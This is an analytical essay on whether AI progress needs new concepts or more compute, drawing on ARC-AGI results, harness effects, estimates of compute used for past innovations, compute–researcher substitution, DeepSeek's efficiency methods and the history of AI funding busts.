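Yann LeCun thinks AI systems are missing a way to predict events in abstract terms. A language model predicts the next token, and an image or video generator may have to predict individual pixels. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) instead compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change. If a cup is about to fall off a table, the system should predict that the cup will land on the floor without predicting the shape of every shard.

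LeCun wants to combine this system with a second one that acts and learns from the results. The second system could use the first to compare plans before trying any of them. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 has followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. For now, this kind of planning works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

JEPA would count as a new concept because it changes what the model learns to predict. A robot that handles unfamiliar objects is a reasonable first demonstration, but it doesn't show that language models can't do the same, or that JEPA would do better at law or programming, where token prediction already works well. LeCun's case is strongest for the physical world, which text describes poorly.

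### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best public test of the claim, because he designed them to test an ability he expected scaled language models to lack. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On this view, a model can do well on familiar tests because it has stored many solutions, and a larger model can store more of them without getting better at unfamiliar problems. Chollet describes the intelligence he wants to test as "fluid, not crystallized" (quoted in Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*).

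In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles takes little knowledge, so memorising text from the internet shouldn't help much.

Chollet's expectation held for several years. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, the released version of o3 scored only 3.0% in May 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% by July 2026.

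ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small games that come without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which depends on the number of actions that change the game:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, and a model can't score more than 100% on any level. A model that takes ten times as many actions as that player scores 1% on the level, so trying everything at random leads to a low score. Later levels count more.

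| Best or notable result on the standard set-up, 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model at release, March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% |

The March figure is revised; the top score in the first version of the results was 0.37%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, planned to let models use at most five times as many actions as the human player. Under that limit, a model that finishes a level earns at least 4% of that level's points, so a model with a total of 0.5% can have finished levels worth no more than an eighth of all the points. The early models were therefore mostly failing to solve the games, rather than solving them inefficiently.

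Astra's 62.7% is harder to interpret because a model could get about that score either by taking 26% more actions than the human player on every level, or by matching the player on levels worth 63% of the points and failing the rest.

### Memory between moves

Astra also scored 99.9%, and the difference comes from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra's run cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter.

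TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the comparison many reports made between the 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. On the games Astra solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast. This suggests Astra could often work out the games with either harness but wasted effort when it had to reconstruct its earlier thinking.

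Sol had also done better with more memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI reported 38.3% after turning on two settings that preserve reasoning and condense old context. Judging by the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the starting score was around 13%, so 7.8% is probably not the right baseline for this test.

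Chollet accepts general settings that all of a company's customers can use, but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. An experiment with Duke University shows why. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. People had worked out the first game and built their solution into the harness. OpenAI's settings contain no solutions, so results obtained with them are better evidence about the model. Those results also show that some apparent gaps in intelligence can come from how a tester connects a model to a task.

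### What the scores refute

The ARC-AGI record is evidence against the claim that pretraining alone would be enough. Larger pretrained models had made very little progress on ARC-AGI-1 before reasoning training raised scores substantially. Suppose that GPT-4o took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, as GPT-4 did, and that every further 70-fold increase added another five points. Reaching 75% would then take about 10²⁶ times GPT-4o's compute. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since benchmark scores rarely rise in a straight line, but no developer could have planned on reaching 75% by pretraining alone.

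The same record counts at least as strongly against the claim that language models were the wrong approach. The systems that now solve these puzzles are still pretrained language models further trained with reinforcement learning. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, using its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is a kind of world model, but it is symbolic and covers only simple games, so it is still some way from the world models LeCun wants for settings such as a kitchen or a road.

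If reasoning training counts as a new concept, then progress did need one, and it arrived while companies were scaling as fast as they could. This fits Chollet's diagnosis of the older models better than his fear that OpenAI had delayed the field by 5 to 10 years, since the first method to do well on his test came from OpenAI.

High scores could still come partly from practice. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company may have trained it on similar games, but doesn't claim that the model saw the actual ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar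 way. If developers have to supply thousands of practice games before a model can play new ones, the result supports Patel's account of where progress comes from. A fair comparison with human players would have to account for the video games they grew up with.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt calls the model a "meaningful step change" in solving unfamiliar environments and in how efficiently it learns to do so. The claim about efficiency matters more here, because Chollet said scaling couldn't provide efficient learning. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

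### What researchers believe

The best-known survey on the question, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, predates nearly all of these results. It had 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can.

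That is a clear majority, but some respondents might have taken "current approaches" to mean pretraining, while others might have included reasoning models, which were six months old at the time. Scaling could also bring a decade of rapid progress without producing AGI. The sample includes few engineers at the largest laboratories, who see more unpublished results than academics do but also have more to gain from optimism.

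Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has argued since 2022 that scaling will not lead to AGI and that researchers need new architectures. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he counts Altman, Sutskever, LeCun and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among those who no longer believe scaling alone is enough. He sees this as a reason to reconsider spending trillions of dollars on data centres.

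Marcus's main evidence is a 2026 talk by Altman. In Marcus's abridged quotation, Altman bet that there is another architecture to be found that would be "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". Altman added that he would use AI to help look for it. About 14 months earlier, Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, so Marcus reads the remark as a retreat.

Marcus's title goes further than the quoted words. Altman bets that a much better architecture exists, but he doesn't concede that AI needs one to reach AGI. The comparison with LSTMs illustrates the difference, because a developer with enough money and patience could in principle have used more compute to make up for even the Transformer's estimated 350-fold advantage. Altman also plans to search with AI's help, which suggests that he sees larger models as a way to find the new architecture.

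Marcus is right that few prominent researchers now defend scaling alone. But companies stopped relying on scaling alone when they adopted reasoning training, so the agreement is less dramatic than it sounds. Whether his stronger claim holds depends on the results of scaling reinforcement learning over the next few years.

### Telling a missing concept from too little scale

A low score doesn't show whether a concept is missing. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, and that gap lasted four years. The score on ARC-AGI-3 was almost as low in March, at 0.5%, but that gap narrowed greatly in six months. How results change with scaling is more informative. If they barely improve when developers increase parameters, data, reinforcement learning and thinking time, each over a wide range, then further scaling is unlikely to be enough. If they improve steadily with any of these, the method may only need more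 of that input, though the price could still be absurdly high.

Even a flat scaling curve is weaker evidence that a new concept is needed than a working alternative is. Researchers could be confident that pretraining lacked something only after reasoning models solved the puzzles with a feasible amount of compute. For sample efficiency, Sutskever treats people as the working alternative, since they show that learning from little data is possible. But he admits that neurons may do more calculation than we think. If they do, machines might need far more compute as well as the right idea.

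Researchers could test sample efficiency by fixing the training data at about 200 million words, the amount a person gets, and using as large a network and as much compute as they liked. Patel's calculation implies that the loss would level off far above that of today's best models. If Gwern's training method or some other change in training kept the loss falling, researchers would have found a missing idea. Byrnes's driving example offers a similar test for physical skills, provided that the learner gets its 18 years of general experience before the 30 hours of lessons.

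New benchmarks are most informative when they are released, before developers can collect practice material. Models scored close to zero on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 at first, then improved rapidly once developers knew the format. If models trained before the next benchmark's release did well on it immediately, it would be hard to argue that models can learn only what someone has prepared them for. If they scored near zero again, that would suggest developers are still teaching models one type of problem at a time.

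None of the ARC-AGI tests measures whether learning lasts. An employer could test this by giving a model one job for six months, with ordinary feedback from colleagues and no engineers preparing new training tasks, and comparing its mistakes in the last month with those in the first. A new employee would normally improve a great deal in that time. If larger models improved no more than smaller ones, that would be evidence for the gap that Sutskever and Sutton describe, even if every larger model made fewer mistakes at the start.

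## Whether new ideas need growing compute

According to the displacement argument, if returns from scaling fell, researchers would look for new concepts and find them. But falling returns would also give investors less reason to pay for more chips. Researchers might then have to search with compute that had stopped growing, or grew only as fast as chips became cheaper. No leading laboratory has worked under those conditions since rapid scaling began, so the evidence on how well the search would go is indirect.

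### Why researchers test ideas at scale

Researchers can't reliably predict from theory whether a change to a neural network will help, so they have to test it. Testing takes little compute if tests on small models are enough to show whether the change helps, but sometimes they aren't. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, appeared in 2019, when researchers tested it mainly on small models that weren't short of memory. According to Josephson, the benefit became clear only after models had grown so large that memory was a serious constraint.

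A small-scale test can mislead. Suppose an innovation has a compute-equivalent gain of (C/10²⁰)^0.1. At 10¹⁸ FLOP the gain is 0.63, so the new method looks worse than the old one. The two methods are equal at 10²⁰ FLOP, and at 10²⁴ FLOP the new method matches the old one run with 2.5 times the compute. A laboratory that tested it only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject it. With a second test at 10¹⁹ FLOP, the laboratory would measure a gain of 0.79 and could guess that the new method would eventually overtake the old one. But if it measured the second gain 10% too low, its forecast for 10²⁴ FLOP would drop from 2.5 to 1.3, which might not seem worth the risk.

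Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments in this way. Josephson replies that even a small experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, the Nvidia chips that many developers train on. Few independent researchers can run experiments that large.

Josephson also estimates that innovations that depend on compute account for perhaps 99% of past gains. But in the paper from the same project, Sanderson and colleagues credit a large portion of the gains to innovations that help at every scale. The arithmetic explains some of the difference. If we multiply the gains they collected for the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and sparse attention, and combine the product with the 3.5-fold gain they measured from compute-independent changes, those three innovations account for about 84% to 87% of the total on a log scale.

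Either way, most of the benefit came from methods that work best at scale. It doesn't follow that those methods were expensive to find.

### What it cost to find 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute it takes to discover new ideas. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. For each one, he added up the calculations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the capacity of the hardware, because some ideas need many chips at once but only for a short time.

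| Innovation | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, as a number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 |
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler form of normalisation) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| ZeRO (divides the work of training among many chips) | negligible | 50 |

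Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute. They do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers only have to check that it runs faster, without training a whole model to see whether it learns as well.

Among the other innovations, compute for the experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware capacity grew about 2.1-fold. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, according to the figure Barnett uses, so spending on the experiments behind a typical innovation roughly doubled each year.

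Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The Transformer is the most informative example in Barnett's list. Its inventors used eight old chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Gundlach and colleagues found that it gained more from scale than any other innovation they measured, but also that it was already well ahead of the LSTM in very small models. A researcher with a modest budget could therefore have noticed that it was good. Finding out that its lead kept growing took far more compute, in later work that Barnett doesn't count.

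His method also leaves out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, so the figures are a lower bound on the compute researchers used. It excludes innovations that closed laboratories never published and everything in post-training. He does not weight the innovations by usefulness either, so losing half of them could mean losing anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths of the benefit. However, researchers under a cap would probably have designed smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones earlier.

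The growth in compute use is harder to interpret. It may show that the ideas needing little compute are running out. It may also show that people with more chips run bigger experiments, whether they need to or not, and Barnett finds that the number of chips and the size of experiments are correlated. If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation that needed training runs would take 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak would need about ten years for that, while a thousand would need about a month. A compute cap that would have allowed half of past innovations could therefore rule out most future ones, if the trend reflects what ideas require.

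### Whether researchers can replace compute

A laboratory short of compute could hire more people to design better experiments and choose among ideas more carefully. To find out how well this works, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers. This number, σ, describes how a firm changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes:

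ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm with a σ of 2 buys about 2% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a firm can keep making progress by adding researchers while its compute stays fixed. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding compute eventually stops helping.

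Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute as the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the two inputs perfect complements.

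An invented laboratory shows how the same history can support both answers.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a unit of compute | 1 | 0.1 |
| Units of compute in a frontier-sized experiment | 1 | 100 |
| Cost of a frontier-sized experiment | 1 | 10 |
| Units of compute bought per researcher | 1 | 100 |
| Frontier-sized experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

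The price of a unit of compute fell by a factor of ten, and the laboratory bought 100 times as many units per researcher, which gives a σ of 2. But the price of an experiment rose by a factor of ten, and the laboratory still bought as many per researcher as before, as if it couldn't manage with fewer. Measuring compute in experiments therefore gives a σ of 0.

Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers learn from calculations in general or only from experiments near the frontier. Whitfill and Wu don't settle on one. The baseline estimate has better data behind it, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result so much.

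The second estimate has another weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every firm spent a third as much on it as on training every year. The exact ratio doesn't matter for σ, because it only changes the constant in the formula. But with a fixed ratio, the number of frontier-sized experiments a firm can run never changes in the data, so a finding that firms always buy the same number is partly built in.

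The assumed ratio also looks wrong for at least one year. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's final training runs at 9.6% of its R&D compute in 2024, so everything else took about nine times as much. The press report may have counted many experimental runs as training. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of each.

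The disagreement may matter less than it seems for a slowdown in scaling. The table shows how much research effort rises when a laboratory adds researchers but no compute. It uses the same kind of formula as Whitfill and Wu, with equal weight on researchers and compute.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | no limit |
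| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If returns from scaling were disappointing, perhaps twice as many people would look for new concepts. That would raise effort by about 40% for any σ in the table except zero. The rows differ greatly only when the number of researchers grows many times over, which is unlikely for people but plausible for AI systems that do research.

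### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a rough research note about whether AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Sceptics often cite an estimate of about 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing. If σ were the same in AI research, AI progress could reach only about six times its present speed, however many AI researchers were added. Forethought considers a limit below 10 times the present speed implausible and one below 30 times doubtful, so it puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

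One of Forethought's reasons is that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Manufacturers can't learn much by making a tiny washing machine, while AI researchers learn a lot from tiny models. Studies of factories also measure what happens when a firm adds more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought adds that researchers could take whichever route needs the least compute, such as improving the software around existing models.

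Its most useful point about a slowdown is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new method reaches a given capability with half the compute, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips.

A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that these don't come to need less compute while the frontier keeps moving. Forethought replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments without algorithmic progress slowing down. Growth rates support the claim that the number has fallen. If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, then after five years the whole stock could perform only about an eighth as many of the largest runs as it could at the start.

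But researchers still had far more compute at the end of that period than at the beginning, so although the record shows that they can manage with fewer frontier-sized experiments, it isn't evidence that they could manage with constant compute.

A slowdown would also change how many frontier-sized experiments a laboratory can run. At present, if a laboratory's experimental compute triples each year and its largest run grows fivefold, that number falls by 40% a year. If the largest run stopped growing and the laboratory's budget stayed constant, cheaper chips would let it run about 40% more of these experiments each year. So even if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, researchers would not run short of frontier-sized experiments, which are essential under that estimate. But the experiments would stay the same size, so researchers might never see a benefit that appears only at larger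 scales.

A METR experiment offers some early evidence on whether AI researchers can make up for a lack of compute. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than those of human contributors. The experiment covered a single optimisation task, and agents are improving quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, accepts that experimental compute could hold back AI research and leaves that problem for later work. Forethought itself gives only a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

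### Methods that suit the compute available

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider what scale-dependent innovations imply if compute stops growing. Economists usually assume that algorithms (A) and training compute (T) simply multiply to give capability (C):

C = A × T

Better algorithms then help just as much when compute is fixed. The appendix compares this with an extreme case in which algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

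C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so capability is 10,000. If researchers improve the algorithms tenfold and compute stays at 100, capability rises to 100,000 under the first formula but stays at 10,000 under the second. In the second case, the new algorithms don't help until somebody buys more chips. When T reaches 1,000, capability rises to a million, whereas the old algorithms would have reached only 100,000. If reality were anything like the second formula, a field without growing compute could have excellent ideas that don't increase capability.

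The appendix then gives a more hopeful explanation for the same evidence, which is that researchers may have found methods that need scale because compute was growing. A laboratory that expects 100 times more compute in three years has good reason to look for methods that will work well at that scale. If it expected no increase, it would have no reason to look for such methods and no way to confirm that they worked, so it might look for ways to get more from small training runs. Economists call this directed technical change, and Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories already focus on small-scale methods to some extent.

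This is the best theoretical case for expecting innovation to survive a slowdown, but it is unproven, because the historical record would look the same if most good ideas do need scale. Academic laboratories, which have been short of compute for years, offer a partial test. They have produced useful refinements but no known replacement for the Transformer that is much better at small scale. However, they may have had little reason to look for one, because a method that helped only small models would have attracted little interest while everyone else was scaling.

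### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

DeepSeek is the usual example of what a lab can achieve when compute is short. US export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections between chips. V3 competed with the leading models of its time. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to Josephson, about an eleventh of the 30.84 million H100 hours Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

 

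Most of that saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, whereas Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. This reduces the computation per token about elevenfold, which could account for nearly the whole difference if the two models trained on similar amounts of text. Mixture-of-experts was an old idea, and Meta could have used it too.

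DeepSeek did add methods of its own. Multi-head latent attention compresses what a model stores about earlier tokens, which saves more memory as models get larger and texts get longer. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek developed GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question, so developers don't need to train a separate model to estimate how good an answer should be. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly with less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for V3, five came from DeepSeek. He suspects even this overstates its share, because developers tend to cite their own work.

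These are better ways to build a language model, and Josephson thinks the most valuable of them work best at scale. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a shortage can push researchers towards efficiency, but much weaker evidence that a shortage leads to new concepts, as the displacement argument requires. Reasoning training comes closest to a new concept, but DeepSeek published its method after OpenAI had shown that such training worked.

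DeepSeek was also short of chips only compared with its richest rivals. To finish V3's final training run in two months, it needed about 1,900 H800s running continuously, roughly 240 times the eight-chip limit in Barnett's calculation. At Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, the run would have cost $4 million to $8 million, excluding earlier experiments. If DeepSeek divided its compute as two other Chinese companies did, its full research and development cost was four to eight times as high.

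Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, also complicates the lesson, because a company that distills a rival's model benefits from compute that the rival paid for. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this with Claude, but the accusation doesn't show how much V3 gained from it, if anything.

Barnett expects export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress, because China already has enough chips for experiments like those he lists, but Josephson expects the controls to slow progress by making the biggest, scale-dependent breakthroughs harder to find and confirm. Both could be right if Chinese laboratories keep producing ideas at a good rate but learn later than their rivals which ones work at scale.

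### Whether poorer laboratories can out-innovate richer ones

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines the broader question of whether companies with a tenth of their competitors' compute can make up for the difference. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The argument for small companies is that they have to be efficient and can afford to take risks. A failed experiment with an unusual design wastes a few million dollars at a small company, but a failed frontier training run wastes hundreds of millions, so the richest laboratories have reason to keep to proven methods. Hooker makes a similar point about managers who prefer predictable projects.

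Epoch AI finds the stronger case is that richer laboratories have an advantage in developing new ideas. They can run more experiments, benefit more from methods that depend on scale, and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

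That last observation doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the same companies also had the most money and many of the best researchers. The Transformer's inventors worked at Google, which had enormous numbers of chips, but they used eight of them to develop it.

Copying published ideas gives poorer laboratories limited help. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, but rich laboratories copy published ideas too, and anyone who copies a method still has to train a new model with it. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, helps more. Epoch AI guesses that it can reduce the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold, and smaller models benefit less. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 62.1% and a 1.5-billion-parameter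 model scored 33.8%.

Copying and distillation both require another laboratory to be ahead. If scaling slowed everywhere, poorer laboratories would catch up with the frontier and then have nobody to learn from. They would also stop falling behind in compute, which might make risky research more worthwhile for them. Today's competition between rich and poor laboratories is therefore an imperfect guide to what would happen if nobody's compute were growing.

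### What a laboratory would gain and lose

A laboratory that gave up large training runs could use the compute for experiments. Suppose experiments already take 70% of its research and development compute, and the speed of research is proportional to the square root of experimental compute. Moving the other 30% to experiments would give researchers 1.43 times as much experimental compute and make research 1.2 times as fast, but the laboratory could do this only once.

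If experimental compute had been growing threefold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues assume, each year without that growth would reduce the laboratory's research speed by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, compared with continued growth.

The 70% is invented, and the real gain is probably smaller. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. The table counts the rest of that compute as experiments.

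| Laboratory | Share outside final runs | One-off rise in experimental compute | Rise in research speed | Time for threefold yearly growth to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 1.43 | 1.20 | 3.9 months |
| MiniMax | 77.4% | 1.29 | 1.14 | 2.8 months |
| Z.ai | 87.7% | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.4 months |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 90.4% | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.1 months |

The square root is only a guess, but the last column doesn't depend on it. For OpenAI, the compute freed by ending final runs equals about five weeks of ordinary growth. Assuming slower growth changes this figure only slightly. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. With chips getting about 1.4 times cheaper each year, compute would grow roughly 2.5-fold, and the freed compute would equal less than six weeks of growth.

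The figures in the table may be too low, because some of the compute outside final runs goes to generating synthetic data and doing trial runs for the next big model. If half of it served those purposes, giving up on larger models would leave OpenAI's researchers with 2.2 times as much compute for other ideas. Threefold growth a year would still provide the same increase in under nine months. The figures may also be too low because Denain and Wu measured spending rather than calculations, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

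Compute would still grow somewhat, since a constant budget buys more as chips get cheaper. The next table compares the invented laboratory under continued threefold growth with the same laboratory after it ends large runs and freezes its budget.

| Years later | Experimental compute, scaling continues | Research speed | Experimental compute, budget frozen | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
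| 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 27 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 1.98 |

A laboratory that stops scaling has more compute for experiments for a few months, then falls further behind each year. After three years, it has about a seventh of the experimental compute it would have had if it had kept scaling. It could still find more new concepts if it devoted a much larger share of its compute to them. If the scaling laboratory used 5% of its compute for new concepts, the other would have to use about 35% to match it.

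"Research speed" here means effort, and progress would rise more slowly than effort because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration has research effort and algorithmic efficiency both growing threefold a year, so laboratories needed ever more effort to keep efficiency improving at a steady rate. Suppose doubling effort multiplies the pace of discovery by the square root of two. In the same model, if effort stopped growing, the yearly gain would shrink from threefold to about 1.5-fold after three years. That figure ranges from about 1.8-fold with weaker returns to effort to about 1.3-fold with stronger returns.

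This model treats progress as smooth, but a new concept might interrupt the decline by giving researchers more easy improvements to find. The first experiments on such a concept could need as little compute as those on the Transformer did. To find out how well the concept scales, however, a laboratory with fixed compute would have to give up other research.

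## Where money and research effort would go if scaling slowed

A laboratory that stops scaling but keeps its budget can still look for new concepts, though slowly. In a real slowdown, it might also lose much of that budget, because investors are paying for today's computers believing that the next models will be much better. The money and people could leave AI altogether, as backers have before, rather than move to other ideas as the displacement argument assumes.

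### The cuts of the 1970s

In the 1960s, the US defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. It gave the money to researchers it knew, without asking for particular results. In 1973, Congress barred the agency from funding work that had no direct military use. The same year, the mathematician James Lighthill published a damning review of AI in Britain. The research council had commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from the country's most important AI laboratory, in Edinburgh.

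Many histories call the years that followed the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up. But in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the cuts hurt a few famous laboratories while AI as a whole kept growing. The AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership is a better measure of interest than of research, but it probably wouldn't have nearly tripled if the field had been collapsing. Haigh thinks the famous laboratories were vulnerable because they relied on a few sponsors, needed expensive computers and had produced nothing with clear commercial potential.

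Researchers changed direction in this period, but not towards neural networks, the approach that eventually won. Programs built for general reasoning had disappointed them, so they concentrated on giving programs more knowledge. Neural networks stayed out of favour, and one of the main textbooks, published in 1983, dismissed them in two sentences, according to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

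### The bust of the late 1980s

The work on knowledge led to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best known, XCON, turned customers' orders for DEC computers into detailed configurations. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it over $40 million a year. Start-ups, large companies and governments rushed into the field. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, when many Americans feared that Japan would take the lead. It chose self-driving military vehicles as one of the initiative's tests.

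Expert systems were expensive to maintain. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own, which few companies could afford. DARPA gave up on its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money to fast numerical calculation. In a third column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Senator concludes in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial hopes drive the booms, but the busts reduce research funding as well as commercial investment.

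Much of the money therefore left AI instead of moving to rival ideas within it. Most established professors seem to have stayed, but grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for students and young researchers. In South Korea, however, AI funding kept rising through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Haigh also supplies the best historical evidence for the displacement argument. He writes that once researchers lost faith in the dominant approaches, AI became more pluralistic and had more room for new ideas. Some of the work that survived became very important later. DARPA's speech recognition projects had gone well, and its funding for vehicle research had supported work at Carnegie Mellon that later developers built on. Research on neural networks continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, and neural networks then came to dominate the field. Cyc, a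 project to write down everyday knowledge as rules, also survived but mattered less. It received more than $500 million and now has 30 million rules, but it has never learned to read and teach itself as its founder hoped.

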